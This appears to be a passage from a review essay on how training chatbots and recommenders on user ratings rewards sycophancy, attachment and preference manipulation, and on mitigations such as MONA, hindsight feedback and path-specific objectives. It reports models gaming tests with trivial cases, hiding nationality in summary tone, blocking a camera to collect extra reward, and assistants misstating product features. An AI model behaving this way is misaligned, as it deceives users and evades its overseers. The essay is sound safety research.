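People confide in chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. On average, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, and even the coldest versions of the chatbot did not deter most people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse, bereavement or thoughts of suicide.

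It is less clear that using this information makes chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's starting opinion and reasons, and sometimes their age, politics and other details. This added only 0.4 points to the average effect, and no method added more than one point. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their chatbots access to earlier conversations. Users clearly noticed, but memory did not change how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot and had little effect on most other measures.

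This weakens the argument, although both studies leave part of it untested. Knowing someone's age may not help much in an argument about tax, but knowing that he badly wants to hear that his business plan is sound could be very useful to a system trained on his approval. Williams and colleagues' chatbots used personal details to work out which simulated users would reward flattery. Nobody has tested whether training on real users' ratings has the same result.

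### A rating from the person just influenced

In a feed rewarded for clicks, a reader clicks on a headline before she reads the article, so the article's effect on her can earn reward only through later clicks. A chatbot's user rates an answer after reading it. If the answer has convinced her that she was right all along, her rating already reflects that, so the chatbot can be rewarded for changing her even if its training considers only one response at a time. Some feeds work the same way, because people watch a video before they press "like".

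Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both how chatbots influenced people and how people rated them. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other half to a version less ready to take their side.

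People who talked to the sycophantic version were afterwards more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment with 804 people who read about invented conflicts produced the same pattern, with larger effects on their judgement.

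A system trained on these ratings would learn to be sycophantic, and its users would become more self-righteous. But the experiment doesn't show that the change in people's judgement caused the higher ratings. Participants may have just enjoyed hearing that they were right, in which case the system would be gaming feedback, with a harmful side effect. The greater trust and willingness to return suggest that the change might also bring in more reward later, but Cheng and colleagues measured people's stated intentions immediately after a single conversation.

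Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

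This correlation has innocent explanations. For example, someone who asks for a complete message to send to his girlfriend may press thumbs-up because he got one. But Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent such messages and later regretted it, in one case saying "it wasn't me". A rating given before the message was sent could not reflect that regret.

An extreme case shows how long the delay can be. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a man, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words over nearly a month. When Brooks realized what had happened and complained to OpenAI, one of the company's replies encouraged him to press thumbs-down on bad responses, but a user has little reason to do that while he still believes he is saving the world.

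But manipulation doesn't always get better ratings. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each person talked to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, or one with the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics.

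In financial decisions, people moved towards a harmful option about 60% of the time with the manipulative assistants and roughly a third of the time with the neutral one (the paper gives both 28% and 36%). In emotional decisions, the rates were 42% and 13%. The list of tactics made no significant difference to these rates.

Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful, but a larger share found the neutral one helpful. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of the neutral assistant's users called it helpful, compared with 86.8% for the assistant with only a hidden goal and 78.9% for the one that also had manipulative tactics. Training on those ratings would have favoured the neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot gained approval by telling people what they wanted to hear, whereas Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistants gained no extra approval by pushing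 people towards something they had not wanted.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues' trial provides the best evidence so far on whether conversation changes what people want. They made five versions of a Llama model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They did this with a *steering vector*, a pattern added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes each weekday. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

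| Measure | Warmer compared with colder versions | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points higher in the first session | Lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher on average | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher on average | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
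| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Measured only before and after |

People therefore came to enjoy the warm chatbots less while becoming more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues compare this with research on addiction, in which people can want something without liking it. About 23% of participants showed this pattern individually. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more will develop this pattern.

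The greater wish for AI companionship is a change in preferences, which most persuasion experiments don't measure. A separate trial with 1,506 people found no such effect a month after a single conversation. So repeated use seems to matter, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials. We also don't know how long the wish lasts once people stop, because the researchers measured it at the end of the four weeks. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

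Whether this change would earn a chatbot more reward depends on how reward is measured. If it comes from users' ratings of each conversation, warmth adds a lot at first and then less and less. If it comes from how often people return, their growing attachment could make warmth add more over time. Han and colleagues at Meta have suggested training on retention, which, on this evidence, could increase the incentive to make people attached. The trial can't confirm this, because participants followed a fixed schedule, so it didn't measure how much they would have used the chatbot by choice.

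Kirk and colleagues set the warmth themselves, so the trial doesn't show that training would produce it. They did find, across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the warmest version was also less appealing. The typical 2025 model was not much less warm than the version that produced the most attachment. A company that trained on its users' reactions could therefore end up with a model near the level of warmth that affects people most, although the trend toward warmer models might also reflect deliberate choices about style.

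Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Personal conversations increased reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, three times as much as warmth did, and the gap grew during the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on mental health or loneliness. People assigned to personal conversations ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

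### Companion chatbots outside the laboratory

Studies of people who already use companion chatbots cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. But people whose friendships were already failing might both use the chatbot more and feel worse. About a quarter of the people surveyed again had stopped using chatbots, so attachment is not permanent for everyone.

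*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks at how dependence develops in individual conversations. Users disclosed a problem, received support, and came back for more guidance. One man repeatedly discussed a girl he liked with a chatbot called Psychologist and came to rely on it for advice about her. The argument predicts this sequence, but people also return to a friend or a doctor who has helped them.

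*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics to keep users from leaving, such as making them feel guilty. In an experiment, these tactics significantly increased engagement. A system trained to prolong conversations could therefore earn more reward by learning them, although a designer could also have written them into its instructions.

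However, the same review describes a trial in which 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Any pleasant daily activity may make people want to continue, so researchers need a comparison like this before they can attribute a habit to conversation with a chatbot.

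### Persuasive ability is not an incentive

The most important objection is that a system can be very persuasive without having any incentive to persuade. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot promoted sponsored books because the researchers instructed it to. Without that instruction, it described sponsored and ordinary books in much the same way. Reward gives a system an incentive to change a person only if the person then gives more reward. When training counts only single responses, a chatbot has no incentive to influence how a user will respond next week, even if it can remember that user.

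Many of the effects also fade or may not extend to behaviour. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI led more of them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The experiments gave no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A chatbot's reward depends on what users do, such as returning or pressing a button, so we may learn little about its effect on that behaviour from experiments on opinions.

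Conversation can also protect people, because they can ask questions, object or leave. With Sabour and colleagues' neutral assistant, people switched to the best option in about 30% of decisions. Burtell and Woodside list reasons why AI might be less persuasive than people, including its lack of a body and first-hand experience, and a general distrust of new technology.

Knowing that an assistant is influencing them seems to protect people only weakly. Werner and colleagues' assistant still steered people who had noticed what it was doing. Salvi and colleagues' warning and labels reduced sales of sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who had decided to keep their book instead of taking a dollar still kept it after the researchers told them exactly which books the chatbot had promoted.

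The argument from conversation is therefore most convincing for flattery and emotional attachment, because the behaviour that changes people can also earn their approval or bring them back. It is much weaker for politics and shopping, where changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily please them. Even for flattery and attachment, the evidence comes from short or artificial trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls for more research under realistic conditions but acknowledges that such experiments are ethically difficult.

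### How to test the interface itself

No published study appears to have trained systems on the same reward through a conversational and a non-conversational interface and compared how much their users changed. Salvi and colleagues held the goal fixed but did not train a system. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner but did not include a feed for comparison.

A suitable experiment could use one language model in two forms, an ordinary chatbot and a writer of personal feeds. The feeds would contain short items on the same topics, which people could read and rate but not answer. Both forms would learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down, with the same horizon and the same number of ratings. Users would spend equal time on each, so that a larger effect from the chatbot could not be due just to more exposure. A third form could choose items from a fixed library, to separate the effect of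 writing from the effect of conversation.

Each form would also need a version trained on ratings from outsiders who never used it. Otherwise, the experiment could not distinguish the effect of training on users' own reactions from the effect of chatting every day. After several rounds of training and a few months of use, everyone would rate the same fixed set of answers. If E is the share of those answers that a group rates thumbs-up, the added effect of conversation is

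$$(E_{\text{chat, users}}-E_{\text{chat, outsiders}})-(E_{\text{feed, users}}-E_{\text{feed, outsiders}})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who used the chatbot trained on its own users approve of 62% of the answers, and the other three groups approve of 55%, 57% and 55%, in the order of the formula. Training on users' reactions would have made people easier to please by seven percentage points through conversation and two through a feed, so conversation would have added five points. If the result were close to zero, the interface would not be making the problem worse, however persuasive chatbots are when told to persuade. Researchers could reduce the risk to participants by keeping to low-stakes topics, such as cooking or films, and by stopping the trial if people showed signs of dependence.

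## Attempts to remove the incentive

Filters did not stop Williams and colleagues' chatbots from manipulating simulated users, because the users' ratings still rewarded subtler manipulation. Adding safety data helped only slightly. Meta limits how its AI characters learn from users' predicted reactions, which weakens the incentive to change users but does not remove it. A more ambitious approach is to change what a system maximizes so that it gains nothing by changing the user.

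### Four designs for an agent that could change its reward

Everitt and colleagues describe four ways to remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward function. In two of them, the agent judges the future by the reward function it has now. At step k, an ordinary agent maximizes the first of these sums, and the redesigned agent maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

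$S_t$ is the state of the world at step t, $\Theta_t$ is the reward parameters at that step, and m is the last step. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the redesigned agent gains nothing by stepping on the parameter squares, because it scores all future deliveries with the parameters it had before it moved.

Such an agent may deliver rocks at first and then, once the user has corrected its parameters, clear them away to make room for diamonds. One variant foresees when it plans that a corrected version of itself would undo its work, so it avoids the user and keeps delivering rocks. This variant also protects the reward function from accidental changes. The other variant plans as if it would always have its present goals, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the parameter squares. It lets the user correct the reward function and ends up delivering diamonds as intended.

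In the third design, *direct learning*, the agent maximizes the reward its designers intended and treats what the user tells it as evidence about that reward. If the agent knows the user is reliable, it visits the user's square as soon as it can.

The fourth design uses the reward function the agent would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the parameters to reward diamonds, so it delivers diamonds. The agent's actual actions cannot change what would have happened under the safe policy.

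Everitt and colleagues' proofs rest on three assumptions about the reward function. It must be *private*, meaning that it cannot directly affect the outside world. Otherwise, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. It must be *uninformative*, meaning that it gives no information about what will happen next in the world. It must also be *state-based*, meaning that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the reward function later becomes.

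| Design | Assumptions | Result in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | All three | Avoids the user, delivers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Private, state-based | Accepts correction, delivers diamonds |
| Direct learning | All three, applied to the user's feedback | Visits the user, delivers diamonds |
| Reward function under a safe policy | All three | Delivers diamonds |

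Even when the assumptions hold, the last two designs give the agent a reason to gather information, which it might do by interrogating the user. Direct learning also relies on the designers to specify how people's feedback relates to what they want, because the agent never observes the intended reward. If the designers assume that feedback is always sensible, the agent will misread feedback that it has corrupted. The safe-policy design avoids this problem, but its agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

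### Why recommenders are harder

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that only the design that ignores later changes could work for a recommender. The other three require the reward function to be uninformative. In a recommender, users' preferences take the place of the reward function, and they inevitably affect the clicks that the system learns from.

The proofs therefore do not apply to recommenders, but this does not mean that the three designs would necessarily tamper with users. In Everitt and colleagues' example of a failure without this assumption, an agent modifies its reward function to learn from the user's reaction, which is different from making the user easier to please. A more basic obstacle is that direct learning needs a fixed intended reward, but the app can change a reader's interests.

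Under the remaining design, a news app would build a model of what a reader likes now and be rewarded for the clicks this model predicts, not the clicks she actually makes. If the app made her anxious to read crime news, it would earn no extra reward, because the model would still reflect her earlier preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say this leaves two hard problems. The model must describe her tastes in enough detail to be useful, and it must keep up when they change for reasons unrelated to the app. If she becomes interested in politics on her own, an app with an outdated model will keep showing her too little of it. Updating the model from her clicks would fix that, but it would also reward the app for influencing her again.

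The choice of learning algorithm does not solve the problem either. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to its reward function. But Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used Q-learning and still polarized its simulated users. It changed what they clicked on, while the function that counted the clicks stayed the same.

### Estimating how people would have changed anyway

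To separate the two kinds of change, designers need to estimate how people's preferences would have developed without the system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using ordinary records of what a recommender showed and what people chose.

They trained a neural network to infer a user's next preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training checked whether the inferred ones predicted the user's next choice. This required an assumption about how people choose:

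$$P(\text{choose } x)\propto e^{\beta\,u^{\top}x}$$

Here x describes an item on offer, u describes the user's preferences, and $u^{\top}x$ measures how well they match. A larger β means the user picks the best match more consistently. Once trained, the network can simulate users of an unreleased recommender. It simulates a user's choice from the new recommender's suggestions, adds that choice to the history, infers the user's next preferences, and repeats.

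The ideal comparison would be someone who could see all the available content and choose freely, but there is no data on such people. Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that shows random items as a stand-in, and called the changes that occur under it "natural preference shifts". They then trained recommenders to maximize a sum of three scores at each step:

$$\hat r_t(u_t)+\hat r_t(u_0)+\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

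The first score measures how well the user's chosen item suits their current preferences. The second uses the preferences they started with, and the third uses the preferences they would have had if the recommendations had been random. If a recommender gets a football fan addicted to crime stories and then recommends those stories, it does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

In the test, each simulated user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and all users began near 130 degrees. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were in two other regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table shows total scores over an episode, averaged across 1,000 users.

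| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone to the same part of the circle. The penalty kept people's preferences much closer to where they had started and to where random recommendations would have taken them. The penalized recommenders' higher sum is less impressive than it looks, because they were trained to maximize it.

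Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but few companies would agree.

These results used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which nobody knows for real people. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on their network's predictions instead, the penalty still worked: the sum was 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. But the network's estimate for the unpenalized recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true score. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but they greatly understated how far the harmful one would move people from the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. A company that approved any recommender with an estimated score above a fixed threshold could therefore approve a harmful one.

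Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would gain by manipulating people, and that real preferences change in more complicated ways. Using a random feed as the baseline is also questionable, since it influences people too. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If a reader discovers chess through the app and comes to love it, the recommender is penalized unless random articles would have had the same effect.

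### Giving no credit for changed preferences

A penalty discourages every departure from the baseline. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead train the agent to disregard any reward that it gains by changing the user. Today's article can affect tomorrow's clicks along two paths:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\qquad A_1\to Z_2\to R_2$$

$A_1$ is the choice of article, and $R_2$ is the reward from tomorrow's clicks. $S_2$ covers things the app may legitimately influence, such as whether the reader is loyal enough to come back. $Z_2$ is the reader's interests. The paper calls this a *delicate* state because interests are easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what they should be.

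The method cuts the arrow from $A_1$ to $Z_2$, along with any later arrow through which the app could indirectly affect her interests. The app evaluates each article as if her interests tomorrow will be what they would have been after a default choice, such as a random article. A crime story then gets credit for bringing her back because she found it useful, but not for making her want more crime stories.

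Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and goes that way. The redesigned agent calculates as if the person will stay there whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short route.

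By the same logic, a news app trained this way could still respond to a reader who had become interested in politics on her own. This avoids the problem of the outdated model, although the app still needs a good estimate of her interests.

It also needs an estimate of how those interests would develop after the default choice. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the separate effect of each path, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

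Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something the system could influence. Interests still changed, but more slowly, and accuracy hardly fell. In this simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, context swapping, slowed the changes at first but led to larger ones by the end.

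Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if people are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. The later experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because X's algorithm made users more conservative, possibly just by promoting popular posts.

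### Whose preferences should count?

All these methods require choosing which version of a person should judge the system. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible choices in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What it is meant to prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Ignoring what people want now | Rewards making people easier to please |
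| Final reward | The person at the end | Judging before people have had time to reflect | Ignores everyone the person was before, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Direct gain from changing later judgements | Locks in old wishes, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | Locking in old wishes | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still change them |
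| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | All influence | Often permits little but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Plans to influence people over time | Still permits clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Judgement by versions they distrust | Designers must decide who is right, and the system may still change people |
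| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the system could produce | Harm by any version's standards | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks optimize real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty are closest to the natural shifts reward.

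Under initial reward, the system gains nothing if people later come to approve of it, but it can still lead them into a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Left alone, he does not pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet he hates it and scores each step of that life at −10.

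Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at 10 and each step of his ordinary life at 0. The assistant encourages him at the first of five steps, and he spends the remaining four as a poet.

| | Judged by Derek as he was at the start | Judged by Derek at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant encourages him throughout | 40 | −40 |

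An assistant that maximizes initial reward makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, even though he comes to hate it. The assistant also changes his preferences, although it gains nothing from the change itself. It would do the same if it used his natural preferences, because he would have stayed ambitious without it. If it maximized real-time reward, it would leave Derek alone, but that objective favoured turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so an objective that protects one person can fail another.

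The last objective avoids choosing between versions of a person by giving each of them a veto. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version thinks it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the designers choose one that cannot be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Doing nothing always passes, because it is as good as itself. Often no other policy does, and more versions can object when a system could change someone in more ways. Bob in his natural state vetoes the conspiracy theories, and Derek as an unhappy poet vetoes the encouragement. But Diana, when tired, also vetoes the nudge to exercise.

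The standard does permit influence in one of the paper's examples. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can persuade him to aim for three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he ends up drinking two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, but the anxious Charlie scores his new life at −5 a day, whereas he scored his old one at −1. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

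"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and concludes that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. If a standard permits only inaction, the paper suggests asking whether anyone should build the system at all. Not building it may be reasonable for a feed that makes people anxious, but much less so for an AI tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to change people.

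### Approval in advance

More recent methods for language models avoid modelling people's preferences and change when feedback counts, or when people give it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a horizon of one with an overseer who thinks further ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

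$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only those whose value the overseer can recognize in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks, two of them with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Correct tests earned reward even if they were too easy. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model tried easy tests during training under both methods, but it learned to rely on them only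 under ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

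In the third task, an agent in a small grid earned reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box, while the MONA agent did not.

The overseer's ignorance of outcomes was essential. In another version of the loan task, a second, unchanging model made the decision using the summary, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision scored. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the second model through the summary's tone, even though its horizon was still one step.

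None of these tasks involved users who could change. In principle, MONA would remove a chatbot's incentive to make someone easier to please next week, because next week's reward doesn't count. But it does not prevent manipulation that raises reward within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot solve sycophancy. If the user is also the overseer, the chatbot can still earn reward by flattering the user into approving. Independent overseers would help, but a company that relied on them would lose much of what it wanted from training on its users' ratings.

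MONA can also make a system less capable, because it rules out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues present it as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for today's.

### Feedback in hindsight

The opposite approach is to let people see the consequences before they rate an answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice may have distorted that prediction. In their method, another language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the rating comes afterwards. What the chatbot says about a product does not affect the simulated outcome of buying it, so training no longer rewards raising false hopes.

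Small Llama models were trained as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. The score was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product she bought lacked a feature she needed. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if she paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400, the score was 0.8.

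When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell below zero. In one case, it said that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when none did. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and it correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and course advice. In their online study, real people made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on hindsight.

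The training also affected the assistants' truthfulness outside shopping, the only task they had practised. On a general test, those trained on immediate ratings were less truthful than the original model, while those trained on hindsight were more truthful.

These results are encouraging for feedback gaming. A customer who rates the chatbot after learning that her restaurant booking doesn't exist will not press thumbs-up. The method is less promising for user tampering, because hindsight helps only if the person looking back still has sound judgement. Bob, for example, would still approve of the conspiracy theories in hindsight. If a system can change the person before they give the later rating, that rating may reward the change.

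MONA and hindsight therefore have opposite weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues argue in the MONA paper that feedback based on outcomes encourages manipulation over several steps, as in the loan task, and that it is safer to judge actions in advance and find other ways to prevent sycophancy. Hindsight seems worth the risk for a shopping assistant that cannot influence the simulated outcome, but it may not be for a companion chatbot that talks to the same person for months.

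### Safety tests and the law

Companies can also test for manipulation before releasing a model. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists capabilities that call for extra safeguards, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's persuasion experiments show what such testing can measure, but they tested what a model could do when instructed. To detect user tampering or feedback gaming, a company would need to test what a model does without those instructions, before and after training on users' reactions. Test conversations should include the personal details and memories a deployed chatbot would have, since benchmarks without them did not detect the selective manipulation by Williams and colleagues' chatbot.

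The law covers some unintended manipulation but largely lets companies choose what to reward. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if they impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers a chatbot that learned to manipulate from thumbs-up ratings, but according to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. Ordinary flattery is probably not harmful enough to be banned. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.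 An early draft would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater engagement, but legislators removed that provision, and the law does not stop a company from using engagement as a training reward.
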